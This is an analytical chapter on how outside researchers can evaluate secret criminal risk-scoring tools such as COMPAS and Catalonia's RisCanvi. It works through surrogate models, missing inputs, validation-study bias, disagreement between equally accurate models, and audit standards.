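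A surrogate model trained on a tool's scores can recover the formula exactly if the data contains every input. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) tested this on a published formula for estimating the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. The formula gives 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The researchers computed the score for 126,457 stops and gave their surrogate 40 inputs to choose from. It assigned weights of 3, 1 and 1 to the correct inputs and zero to the rest.

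The same method did much worse on COMPAS. With ProPublica's Broward data, the surrogates typically missed a person's decile by about 2 points, and a flexible machine-learning model did no better than a simple one. If the scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10, guessing the average for everyone would miss by about 2.9 points, so the visible inputs explain roughly half of the variation. A 2-point miss can also move a person from a 3 (low risk) to a 5 (medium risk).

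### The missing-input problem

A surrogate model will attribute the effect of a hidden input to whichever visible input is correlated with it. This is a bigger problem than low accuracy, because anyone can measure accuracy.

Suppose a tool's score is 2 plus twice a hidden employment scale, on which 0 means steady work and 3 means no work. The formula ignores group membership. People in Group A average 1.5 on the scale and people in Group B average 1.0, so their average scores are 5 and 4. An evaluator who has the scores and each person's group, but not the employment scale, would wrongly estimate that belonging to Group A adds 1 point. This error equals the hidden input's weight times the difference between the groups' averages on the scale, or 2 × 0.5. Data on more people would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this error.

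Adding visible inputs to the regression helps only to the extent that they correlate with the hidden one. If the employment gap between the groups is 0.3 among people with the same number of prior arrests, a regression that includes prior arrests still attributes 0.6 points to membership in Group A.

The error can also hide a real effect of group membership, as the second row of the table shows.

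| Hidden formula | Average score, Group A | Average score, Group B | Points the regression credits to Group A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 × employment | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| The same, plus 1 point for being in Group B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1 point for being in Group A | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Neither a large group effect nor a zero one therefore settles whether the formula uses group membership.

### ProPublica's regression on race

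ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 Broward defendants. The regression predicted whether a person scored 5 or more (medium or high) from race, sex, age band (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of priors, whether the charge was a misdemeanor, and whether the person reoffended within two years. Being black multiplied the odds of a medium or high score by 1.6.

The reporters wrote that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. That figure describes one kind of defendant, a man aged 25 to 45 with no priors and a felony charge who did not reoffend. The regression gives him an 18% chance of scoring 5 or more if he is white and a 26% chance if he is black. With five priors, his chances would be 45% if white and 57% if black, a relative difference of only 26%. The reporters' 77% figure for the violence score also describes the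 man with no priors.

The regression did not include the questionnaire answers about work, drugs or friends. If black defendants in Broward reported more unemployment than white defendants with similar records, the regression would attribute any resulting difference in scores to race, as in the employment example.

Northpointe objected that the regression was misspecified. In ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters answered that they were testing whether race was associated with higher scores after controlling for age, sex and criminal history, not predicting who would reoffend. They added that they had also controlled for later offenses. This helps a little, because people with hidden risk factors reoffend more often, but later offenses are only a partial and weak proxy for those factors, since many people with serious problems are not rearrested.

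The regression shows that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar court records. It does not show that COMPAS uses race, or that the defendants were alike in the ways the tool measures. The difference still matters to a county, because a tool that adds points for unemployment can widen a racial gap even if race is not an input.

### The lower edge of the scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) tried to work around the missing inputs in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They used the company's description to isolate one part of the formula at a time, instead of fitting a model to everything at once. The table shows how many of the underlying questions they could answer from public records.

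| Scale | Questions with public data | Score that uses the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal involvement | 4 of 4 | General |
| History of violence | 8 of 9 | Violence |
| History of noncompliance | 3 of 5 | Violence |
| Vocation and education | 0 of 12 | Both |
| Substance abuse | 0 of 10 | General |

(Their count of 12 questions on vocation and education may explain the item missing from the 2012 guide's violence score. With the other two scales and the two ages, it makes 28. It does not fit the guide's 25 items for the general score.)

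The method starts from the violence formula printed in the guide, a weighted sum in which only age and age at first arrest can lower the score. It then takes four steps:

1. Plot everyone's raw score against age. The lowest scorer among the 30-year-olds should be someone with zero on every scale whose first arrest came at 30. The lower edge of the plot therefore shows what age contributes without anything else.
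2. Check the shape of the edge. If the printed formula is literally true, the edge is a straight line.
3. Subtract the edge from each person's raw score. What remains should come from the other inputs.
4. Test whether criminal history or race helps to predict the remainder.

The method can work with unmeasured inputs because, for most ages, it needs only a few people whose hidden answers add nothing to their scores. Rudin and colleagues could not check those answers. But at many ages, several people at the lower edge of the scores had the same raw score, up to seven at a time, which would be unlikely if their hidden answers varied.

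The edge was a curve, and the researchers fitted equations to it. The table gives the contribution of age at five points, calculated from those equations.

| Age | General raw score | Violence raw score |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | −1.19 | −1.88 |
| 22 | −1.41 | −2.65 |
| 30 | −1.86 | −3.21 |
| 40 | −2.28 | −3.75 |
| 60 | −2.79 | −4.43 |

On the violence scale, aging from 18 to 22 lowers the score more than aging from 40 to 60. For a 30-year-old with a violence raw score of −2.0, inputs other than age would have to account for the remaining 1.21.

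The curve also roughly agrees with the guide's example of a hypothetical man. The published boundaries imply that his raw score is between 1.0 and 1.5 higher at age 25 than at 51, and the curve gives a difference of 1.33. The edge cannot be used to separate the effects of age and age at first arrest, though, because the two are equal for most of the people who define it.

Rudin and colleagues then looked for an effect of criminal history in the remainders. The general remainder had no clear lower edge when they plotted it against prior charges, and machine-learning models given the criminal history items predicted it poorly. The violence remainder had a sharp edge against the history of violence items, but subtracting that part made little difference to the rest. They concluded that both scores depend only weakly on criminal history, which would mean that the scores depend on other inputs,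 perhaps the answers about work, schooling and drugs.

They tested whether race mattered by predicting the remainders with and without it. Adding race cut a linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 for the general score and from 0.472 to 0.464 for the violence score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the typical error is not very sensitive to differences between groups. For two groups of equal size, a gap of about 0.2 points in the raw score would produce the drop from 0.573 to 0.562. In the guide's composite norm table, deciles 7 and 8 are each 0.2 points wide, so a racial gap of around one decile could go undetected by this test. Because of the missing-input problem, nobody could tell whether such a gap came from the formula or from the answers.

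The criticism of ProPublica's age bands is more convincing. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. The fitted curve puts a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old almost 0.8 points apart on the general scale, yet the regression placed them in the same age band. Some of the effect attributed to race is therefore probably due to age. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019) suggest the more cautious approach of finding every model that reproduces the scores about equally well and reporting the range of their reliance on race.

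### The company's objections

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza of Northpointe wrote a reply, which Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quoted and answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

Jackson and Mendoza called the printed formula a "clearly informal description". They wrote that the guide is for practitioners and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond its scope. The researchers replied that the formula is an equation, and that any practitioner or reporter could read it as they had. Both sides now appear to agree that COMPAS transforms age before weighting it, though the equation does not show this.

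The company next objected to a check on the subtraction. The researchers had shown that machine-learning models predicted the remainder almost equally well with and without age, and concluded that the curve had captured all of age's effect. Jackson and Mendoza pointed out that both sets of models included age at first arrest. For anyone whose first arrest was the current one, this is the same as current age, so the models "without age" still had that person's age. The researchers answered that they had found no separate effect of age at first arrest, but this doesn't address the objection that it can act as a proxy for current age. The evidence for the curve does not depend on this check.

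The most damaging objection was that COMPAS counts arrests, while the researchers had counted charges. When they repeated the analysis with arrests, the relationship between criminal involvement and the remainder of the general score had a clearer lower edge. They accepted that cleaner records might make it possible to work out how the general score uses criminal history. The finding that the scores depend only weakly on criminal history is therefore unreliable, at least for the general score.

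Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency already has full access to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. The researchers replied that the person who receives the score does not. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Severson's study for the Bernalillo County jail, which reported in 2026 that the weights were still proprietary. The company had described the model as a logistic regression on a few transformed inputs, and the researchers asked why such an ordinary model needed protection. They welcomed what they understood to be a plan to publish the model under a patent.

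### Comparing a model of the scores with a model of the outcomes

A surrogate model shows how a tool uses an input but not whether later arrests justify that use. Distill-and-Compare adds a second model to check this. Tan and colleagues fit a mimic model to the tool's scores and an outcome model to the actual outcomes. Both models use the same people and inputs, and both add up a separate curve for each input, so the researchers can subtract one model's curve for an input from the other's. Where the mimic model's curve is higher, the tool treats that value of the input as riskier than the outcomes support.

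A test of the approach used a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The public data had 16 inputs, and the police said the score used eight of them. The mimic model gave no importance to the other eight, including race and sex, although they helped the outcome model predict shootings.

For COMPAS, the two models were closely matched on the number of priors and on ages from 20 to 70, but differed on race and sex. The mimic model rated black defendants higher, and white defendants lower, than the outcomes warranted. It also rated women too high and men too low, which fits ProPublica's finding that women rated high risk reoffended less often than men with the same rating.

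The method also includes a test for missing inputs. Suppose a 40-year-old with a short record has no job and a serious drug problem, scores 8 and is soon rearrested. If the models lack the answers about work and drugs, the mimic model will predict a low score and the outcome model will predict a low chance of rearrest. If both models are often wrong about the same people in this way, the sizes of their errors will be correlated.

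The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.13 for COMPAS and at most 0.03 for the other three tools that Tan and colleagues examined. They concluded that ProPublica's data probably lacks important inputs. A small sample is less likely to explain the poor fit, because adding 3,000 people cut the typical error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

The test cannot identify the missing inputs, and it can't detect one that raises scores without predicting new offenses, which is the kind a defendant would most want to challenge. A positive result also undermines the accompanying comparison, because if the data lacks important inputs, the gap between the two race curves may come from those inputs, as it may in ProPublica's regression.

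The two studies disagree about the youngest defendants. Tan and colleagues' mimic model gives 18- and 19-year-olds low scores, whereas Rudin and colleagues' curve puts the highest risk at age 18. ProPublica's age column may be part of the reason, because people it lists as 18 were 15 to 17 when assessed. Rudin and colleagues recalculated age at the assessment date, but Tan and colleagues may have used the column as published. Only 3% of people in the file were between 18 and 20, so a few unusual cases could also change the curve's shape.

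### Low scores for long records

Partial knowledge of a formula can also help an evaluator find individual scores that look wrong. Rudin and colleagues searched the Broward data for people with serious records and low violence scores. One person with 22 arrests and 40 charges, including robbery with a deadly weapon, scored 1. Another with 24 arrests and 36 charges, including first-degree murder, scored 3.

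Unmeasured problems could explain a score that looks too high but not one that looks too low, because they add points and only the two ages subtract them. The researchers argued that scores that low should be impossible unless someone had entered the inputs wrongly or left them out.

A low score for someone with a long criminal record is not necessarily a mistake. The company's own guide describes a hypothetical 51-year-old whose history of violence is in the top decile but whose score is in decile 3. By the fitted curve, a 60-year-old starts about 1.6 points below a 25-year-old on the violence scale, so an older person can have a long record and still score low. The published list of cases gives arrests and charges but not ages. If the person with 22 arrests was 25, an error is very likely, but if he was 65, the score may be correct under the formula. An evaluator would need the person's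 age and completed questionnaire before calling such a score a mistake.

Some surprising scores also follow from the tool's rules. One defendant charged with kidnapping had no earlier charges and got a 1, because neither recidivism score counts the current charge.

If 1% of answers were entered wrongly, a 137-item questionnaire would average 1.4 mistakes per form, and a quarter of forms would have none. Rudin and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they suggest that this error rate on more than 100 questions could put several mistakes on almost everyone's form. For the 28 items behind the violence score, about one form in four would have at least one mistake.

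Publishing a formula does not prevent data-entry errors. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system. A court then released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. But with a public formula, anyone who has the correct history can recalculate the score and see how much the error changed it.

### Glenn Rodríguez

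Glenn Rodríguez, the New York prisoner in Wexler's example, could not do this with his own score. According to The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), Rodríguez, then at the Eastern Correctional Facility, had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. The parole board turned him down in 2016, which the article attributes to a high COMPAS score. Before returning to the board in 2017, he found the mistake in his inputs but could not persuade anyone to correct it. He argued for parole in spite of the unchanged score, and the board released him.

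Like Loomis, Rodríguez could check his answers but not their effect. To work out the effect, he would need to know how the answer changes its scale, how much weight the scale has, and how far his raw score is from the next decile boundary. The guide's norm table could help with the distance if he knew his raw score and norm group, but the other two are secret. Correcting the answer might have moved him from 8 to 5 or changed nothing, so Rudin and colleagues go further than the evidence when they call the score itself "miscalculated".

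The state could have settled the question by entering the questionnaire again with the one answer corrected and comparing the two results. It would not have needed to see the weights, because the software applies them. An agency could offer this rerun to anyone who disputes an answer, and a lawyer who cannot get the formula should ask for one. The rerun has to use the version and norm group that produced the original score, or the comparison will mix the effect of the correction with the effects of other changes.

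### How a hidden weight conceals youth

Rodríguez knew which answer to dispute, but even when all of a person's answers are correct, a judge may misunderstand why they scored high. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* (Stevenson and Slobogin, 2018) identifies age as the clearest example.

Researchers fitted regressions to the violence raw scores of 4,020 Broward defendants and measured how much of the variation in scores each set of inputs explained.

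| Inputs in the regression | Variation in violence scores explained |
|---|---|
| Age, criminal history, current charge, sex and race | 72% |
| Age and number of prior arrests | 68% |
| Age alone | 57% |
| Criminal history and current charge | About 20% |
| Sex and race | 10% |

For the general score, age alone explained 27%. Stevenson and Slobogin gave each year of age its own term, which allows a curve of any shape, although Rudin and colleagues criticized the study for using only linear models. Stevenson and Slobogin acknowledge that the missing-input problem applies. Young people are more often out of work, so some of the 57% may come from the hidden employment answers.

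They reply that it makes little difference in practice whether age raises the score directly or through employment, because the young get much higher scores either way. That is right for a judge who wants to know whom the tool rates as dangerous, but a defendant trying to find out which answer to correct needs to know the difference. The lower-edge method, which has different weaknesses, also found a large effect of age. According to the company's own guide, age carries a lot of weight in the violence score, and a young, unemployed person who was first arrested early and has failed on supervision can score medium or high without any arrest for violence.

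(Their finding that 18-year-olds score twice as high as 40-year-olds means less than it seems. The raw scores in the data are negative, so they added 5 to each, and the ratio depends on the number added.)

Youth can count both for and against a defendant at sentencing, because young people are more likely to reoffend but American courts tend to regard them as less to blame. Stevenson and Slobogin imagine James, who is 18 and charged with possessing marijuana, and Carl, who is 40, charged with aggravated assault, and has a prior conviction for armed robbery. Both could get the same violence score, James mostly because of his age and Carl mostly because of his record. A judge who sees only "high risk" may take the label as a judgment of James's character and punish him for being young, while believing that the sentence already makes allowance for his youth.

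Publishing a tool's weights does not ensure that judges know how it works. On Virginia's public worksheet for larceny, being 18 instead of 50 adds 21 points, while three or more adult felony convictions add 15. Yet in a survey of the state's judges, only 29% said they were very familiar with their risk tool. In *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a commentary on an article by Rudin and colleagues, Chouldechova argues that a simple public formula does not guarantee good decisions, because officials combine the score with other considerations and no formula describes how they do it.

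Stevenson and Slobogin propose printing beside each score the three inputs that contributed most to it. James's report might list his age, his pending charge and a missed court date. A company could do this without disclosing its weights. Outsiders would have to trust that it had picked the right three, but they could test the list by asking the agency to rerun James's questionnaire with his age changed to 40.

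## Weighing developers' validation studies and evaluations with full data

Outside researchers who fit a surrogate model have to work without the tool's weights or the answers to its questions. Developers have both, and the agencies that use a tool have at least the answers. Much of the evidence on risk tools comes from developers, agencies, or researchers they give access to. Readers who cannot repeat these studies have to judge them by who did them and how.

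### Questions for any validation study

The answers to seven questions usually decide how much weight a validation study deserves:

- Who ran it? Developers know a tool best and lose most from a bad result.
- Who paid for it, and could the payer have stopped publication?
- Which version, norm group and cut-offs did the researchers test?
- Whom did they follow? A result for people on probation is weak evidence about people awaiting trial.
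- What counted as failure, and over how long?
- Did the researchers release the data, or at least the number of people and reoffenders at each score?
- Did they report calibration as well as AUC?

Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022), in *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, write that government agencies fund most validation research and that many of them hire the developers to do it. For example, equivant's *An Examination of the COMPAS Classification* is a study of 35,923 jail bookings for a sheriff who uses the company's software. Two Northpointe researchers did the same for the Bernalillo County jail in 2020. A developer can do this work quickly because it already understands the data, but the customer is asking a supplier to evaluate its own product.

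### Whether developers get better results

The main evidence on this is an earlier meta-analysis that Fazel and colleagues cite and that some of them co-wrote. It pooled 83 studies of nine tools for predicting violence and other offending, with 30,165 people in 104 samples. For 12 of the samples, a designer of the tool co-wrote the study.

The team measured accuracy with the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who goes on to offend, divided by the odds that it flags someone who does not. The ratio was 6.2 in the designers' samples and 3.1 in the rest. If two tools each flag 30% of the people who do not offend, the one with a ratio of 6.2 flags 73% of those who do, and the one with a ratio of 3.1 flags 57%.

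The researchers suggested that designers may report better results because they train assessors better and follow the manual more closely, because they leave poor results unpublished, or because they test a tool on people like those they built it for. Only leaving poor results unpublished is bias in the ordinary sense, but an agency should discount the designers' figures in the other two cases as well, because its own staff and population will not match theirs.

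The finding is less secure than the doubled ratio suggests. The gap was no longer clear when the team counted only the high band as flagged. COMPAS was not among the nine tools, and none of the 12 designers' samples involved the LSI-R, so applying the result to either one means extrapolating from other tools.

The team also found that none of the 25 studies co-written by a tool's designer or translator had a statement disclosing that interest. Readers therefore have to recognize the names, which include Brennan, Dieterich, Mendoza and Jackson for COMPAS, and Andrews, Bonta and Wormith for the Level of Service tools. *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the Compas Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009), Northpointe's best-known study of its own tool, followed 2,328 people on probation and reported acceptable predictive validity for most of the tool's scales.

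### The 2022 review of sentencing tools

Fazel and colleagues searched for every study that had tested one of 11 common tools on new groups of adults. They found 36, covering 597,665 people. The tools' developers had co-written nine of these studies, which contained 70% of the people.

Four of the 11 tools had no independent test, including Ohio's ORAS, whose items and points are public. Publishing a formula lets outsiders test a tool, but someone still has to get the data and do the analysis.

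The researchers based their main results on the 16 independent studies with more than 500 people, to avoid bias from developers' involvement and the imprecise estimates that small samples give. They found that smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy. AUCs in the 16 studies ranged from 0.57 to 0.75. Six of these studies tested the LSI-R, and their pooled AUC was 0.64. COMPAS and the LS/CMI had one study each, too few to rank either against other tools.

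Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, and both tested the Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual offenses. In the larger one, the tool predicted 190 reoffenders for every 100 who reoffended, an error that an AUC would not have shown.

The review rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies at high risk of bias. The rating comes from a checklist for medical research, and studies can fail it for very different reasons. In ten of the studies, researchers could see new offenses in only one state, a problem that also affects the Broward data. Others handled unequal follow-up periods badly, the kind of mistake that left 998 extra reoffenders in ProPublica's file.

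By contrast, the reviewers faulted a study of 25,009 California parolees for omitting the margin of error around its AUC. With that many people, the margin is about 0.01 or less, and anyone with the counts can calculate it. Fazel and colleagues themselves suggest that the checklist may be too strict for crime research, so it helps to find out which item a study failed before dismissing it.

Newer reviews address other questions. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations*, by Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, covers literature up to November 2022 on tools used on psychiatric patients. A 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues compared tools with unstructured professional judgment, and Severson cites it for the finding that tools are generally more accurate.

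### Tests by agencies and universities

The California study was the only large independent test of COMPAS in the review. Three of its four researchers later published a larger one, *An Analysis of Prisoner Reentry and Parole Risk Using COMPAS* (Zhang, Roberts and Farabee, 2014), which followed 91,334 parolees for up to two years and recorded new arrests for any crime and for violence. In that study, four basic facts, including age and prior arrests, predicted arrest about as well as COMPAS did.

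The researchers had the scores and arrest records but not the weights, so they could show that the rest of the questionnaire added little, but not why. Northpointe might have given those questions little weight, or the answers might have been unreliable. There was reason to suspect the answers. According to the California State Auditor's *Department of Corrections and Rehabilitation* (2011), staff read multiple-choice questions to prisoners and could not verify most of the replies.

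The California State Auditor reported that nobody had tested Northpointe's risk score on California prisoners when the corrections department planned to adopt it. Instead of validating the score, the department wrote its own formula, the California Static Risk Assessment, and began using it in February 2009. It later arranged for Northpointe to add the formula to the COMPAS software, which only the company could modify. The department kept the COMPAS questions about needs, but the auditor recommended suspending their use until the department had a plan to measure their effect on reoffending.

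Lansing (2012), *New York State COMPAS-Probation Risk and Need Assessment Study*, included a calibration check, which is rare. It compared the expected and actual rearrest rates of people on probation at each decile and found them closely aligned. How much this shows depends on where the expected rates came from. If the analyst derives them from the same people, a close match is almost guaranteed, so the check can reveal poor calibration only if the rates were fixed in advance.

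Broward County also had a validation study. Blomberg, Bales and colleagues (2010) prepared *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* for the sheriff's office three years before the first scores that ProPublica obtained. The study supports the validity of those later scores only if the county was still using the same scales, norm group and cut-offs.

A study can also be independent of a tool's developer but not of its users. Fass, Heilbrun and colleagues (2008), in *The LSI-R and the COMPAS*, tested the two tools on a total of 975 men. Three of the four authors worked at universities and the fourth at Community Education Centers, a private corrections company. Fazel and colleagues' review lists 696 men for the LSI-R and 276 for COMPAS, so the two AUCs appear to come from mostly different men and are a poor basis for choosing between the tools.

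### A jail study with an unsuitable yardstick

Severson's 2026 draft report on the Bernalillo County jail looks at a different outcome, whether people broke jail rules. The jail uses COMPAS to place people in minimum, medium or maximum security, and Severson checked how many at each level committed an infraction.

| Security level | Bookings | Had an infraction | Average stay | Infractions per 1,000 people per 30 days held |
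|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 16,356 | 9.9% | 22 days | 235 |
| Medium | 21,902 | 16.6% | 39 days | 240 |
| Maximum | 1,912 | 26.6% | 63 days | 276 |

People in maximum security were 2.7 times as likely to have an infraction as people in minimum security, but they also stayed 2.9 times as long. For equal time held, their infraction rate was only 17% higher. COMPAS has some predictive value, because 49% of people in maximum security and 33% in minimum would have a first infraction within 90 days. But Severson writes in his closing discussion that maximum-security bookings had nearly three times the misconduct rate after adjusting for time held, which is inconsistent with his own table.

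The AUC was 0.585. Severson had only the three security levels, not the underlying scores, and he rightly notes that this probably lowers the figure. He calls the result "fair" on a published scale that equivant also uses, but it falls short of "good" on every scale he lists. He adds that it is typical for predictions of misconduct in custody, citing Fazel and colleagues, but their review excluded studies of misconduct in institutions.

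Severson concluded that the results support continuing to use COMPAS as one part of the jail's approach. He compared accuracy by age and sex but not by race. Because the weights are secret, he could not tell whether the jail would do as well with a shorter list of questions.

### RisCanvi

Catalonia's prisons have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009. It combines 20 static and 23 dynamic inputs in a logistic regression and gives a low, medium or high risk rating, which staff consider when deciding on parole and prison conditions. Prisoners and staff generally cannot see the scoring rule, but the justice department shares data with researchers who apply for it.

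For *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) obtained records of 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, with all 43 inputs from each person's last assessment. A 2024 outside audit by the firm Dribia had already found that RisCanvi missed many reoffenders and had different false positive rates for Spanish nationals and foreigners.

RisCanvi predicts whether someone will return to prison to serve a new sentence within five years of release. Officials had labeled outcomes by hand, which is slow because a return to prison does not always follow a new crime. Courts sometimes send people back for offenses that predate their first term. Singh and Castillo wrote a program that goes through each person's cases in five steps:

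1. Skip the case that led to the sentence the person has just finished.
2. If a case ended in a conviction, find the earliest crime in it that took place after the release.
3. If a court ordered detention before trial, use the date of detention.
4. Ignore all other cases.
5. Label the person a reoffender if the earliest of these dates is within five years of release.

Researchers at the justice department checked random samples of the labels and explained any errors, which Singh and Castillo corrected by revising the rules. The final program reproduced the official labels for every release from 2010 to 2015. Late verdicts may still be a problem, because the follow-up for people released in 2019 ended in 2024, and some crimes from that year may not have reached a verdict when the researchers drew the data. This could be one reason only 29% of the 2019 group reoffended, compared with 44% of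 those released from 2010 to 2014.

### Results against the tool in use

Singh and Castillo built their models on people released earlier and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019. The training group included everyone released from 2010 to 2014 but only the reoffenders from 2015 to 2018, because nobody could yet be sure who else would stay out for five years. As a result, about 55% of the training group were reoffenders. Barenstein found the same kind of imbalance in the Broward file. The test group does not have this imbalance, so the comparison is fair, but the training data made the new models overestimate reoffending.

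The table compares RisCanvi with CatBoost (a complex machine-learning model that the 2024 audit recommended), a simple points formula, and a "lowest-risk" rule that combines many such formulas. The gaps are the largest differences in error rates between any two groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

| Model | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positives | Largest gap in false negatives |
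|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points | 15.0 points |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points | 5.4 points |
| Points formula | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points | 5.9 points |
| Lowest-risk rule | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points | 5.9 points |

RisCanvi is no more accurate than rating everyone low risk, which would be right 71% of the time. Of the roughly 545 people who reoffended, RisCanvi flagged about 85 and the lowest-risk rule flagged about 375. But the lowest-risk rule also flagged about 370 people who did not reoffend, compared with about 70 for RisCanvi. Those extra mistaken flags are probably acceptable if a flag leads to extra help, but if it leads to denial of parole, about 300 more people who did not reoffend would lose parole.

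Singh and Castillo call their models significantly more accurate because they use balanced accuracy, which averages the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. By that measure, RisCanvi scores 55% and the lowest-risk rule 71%. Some of the difference comes from RisCanvi's high cut-off. The diagnostic odds ratio, which depends less on the cut-off, is 3.4 for RisCanvi and 5.8 for the lowest-risk rule, so the new models probably rank people better. An AUC for each would be firmer evidence, but the main comparison does not include one.

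The half-point gap in false positives is also weaker evidence than it looks. Women made up under 4% of all releases, so the test year probably included about 70 women, fewer than 40 of whom did not reoffend. One more wrongly flagged woman would raise their false positive rate by nearly three points.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The points formulas use whole-number weights that are never negative, so a person who makes progress on a dynamic input can never score higher for it. RisCanvi does not guarantee this. Singh and Castillo searched for formulas whose error was within one percentage point of the best formula's and whose error rates differed least between groups. They kept 78, and their weights varied widely.

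Equally accurate models can disagree about individual people. Suppose three models assess the same three people and each misjudges one. If they all misjudge the same person, they agree about everyone. If each misjudges a different person, two of the three pairs of models disagree about each person, so agreement is only 33%.

If r out of K models are wrong about someone, r × (K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person. Agreement is therefore lowest when the errors are spread evenly across people. If each of the 78 formulas were wrong about 35% of people, like the points formula in the table, two formulas picked at random could agree as little as 54% of the time.

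The actual figure was 91%. For nearly 70% of the people, all 78 formulas gave the same rating. For the rest, who were mostly close to the cut-off, the rating depended on which of several equally defensible formulas the prison used.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, following the legal principle that doubt favors the accused. Compared with the single points formula, this cut false positives from 43% to 28% but raised false negatives from 17% to 31%. The researchers acknowledge that the rule's success in the test is partly due to the training data. The formulas were flagging too many people, so a rule that lowered scores was likely to help.

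The 78 formulas shared the same inputs, training data and constraints, so the 91% figure is not evidence that an open model would agree with COMPAS about individuals. Other researchers have found much more disagreement among models fitted to the Broward data, and Dressel and Farid's volunteers agreed with COMPAS about only 69% of defendants.

### What a closed tool would put out of reach

Some of this work needs only the cooperation of an agency, and the rest needs the formula. The table applies each part to COMPAS.

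| Finding about RisCanvi | What the researchers needed | Could outsiders do it for COMPAS? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected outcome labels | Court and prison files, and legal advice | Yes, if the agency shares the files |
| Error rates, and gaps between groups | Scores and outcomes | Yes, as ProPublica did |
| Better formulas from the same inputs | Every person's answers | Only if the agency shares the answers |
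| How many people equally good formulas disagree about | Every person's answers | Only if the agency shares the answers |
| Whether progress always lowers the score | The formula | No, though reruns of the software could reveal exceptions |
| How the tool's own weights compare with the alternatives | The formula | No |

Agencies could therefore make most of it possible without the company. Access still depends on trust, which usually comes from a working relationship. The two researchers disclose a long collaboration with the Catalan justice department's research center, whose staff Castillo's university had trained in 2021. The department's researchers checked the labels but took no part in the modeling. The data are available only on request, so another team would need the department's permission to check the results.

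### Audits that satisfy a standard

If outsiders cannot check a tool, a court or legislature may require an audit instead. The DNA software that defendants fought to inspect in *Pickett* and *Anderson* is already subject to one. Forensic laboratories test such programs before using them in casework, and a 2020 standard, ASB 018, sets out what the tests should cover. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared five laboratories' published test reports with the standard.

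All five reports could pass as compliant with the standard but left the main questions open. The drafters wanted laboratories to test the whole process, including the choices analysts make, but the reports mostly covered tests of the software alone. The drafters also expected laboratories to restrict use of the software where it had failed, but the reports did not describe errors as failures and set no such limits. They also omitted details an outsider would need to verify the results.

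Jin and colleagues blame the standard's wording, which leaves key terms undefined and often requires laboratories only to "address" or "consider" a subject, which they can do with little or no testing. Five reports are a small sample, and the laboratories may have done more than they published. Nathaniel Adams, the defense expert in *Pickett*, is a co-author, so the question of who ran the study applies here too. But the reports are public, so anyone can compare them with the standard.

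Judges in two federal cases excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests had covered. A defendant cannot make that argument if the laboratory sets no range. Compliance with published standards can also count against the defendant. In *Anderson*, the trial court treated the software's compliance as a reason to admit the evidence.

A rule that risk tools must be "validated" has the same weakness. Unless the rule defines "validated," a county could satisfy it with a developer's study that reports one AUC for a few hundred people in another state. A stricter rule would specify the outcome and follow-up period, require a calibration table for each group, and state what the agency must do if the tool fails.

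It would also set a minimum sample size. Fazel and colleagues cite a guideline of at least 100 people who have the outcome, which means about 500 people if 20% reoffend. At the 3% rate of violent arrest before trial that Pollanen uses as an example, the sample would need more than 3,300 people, all scored with the same version of the tool.
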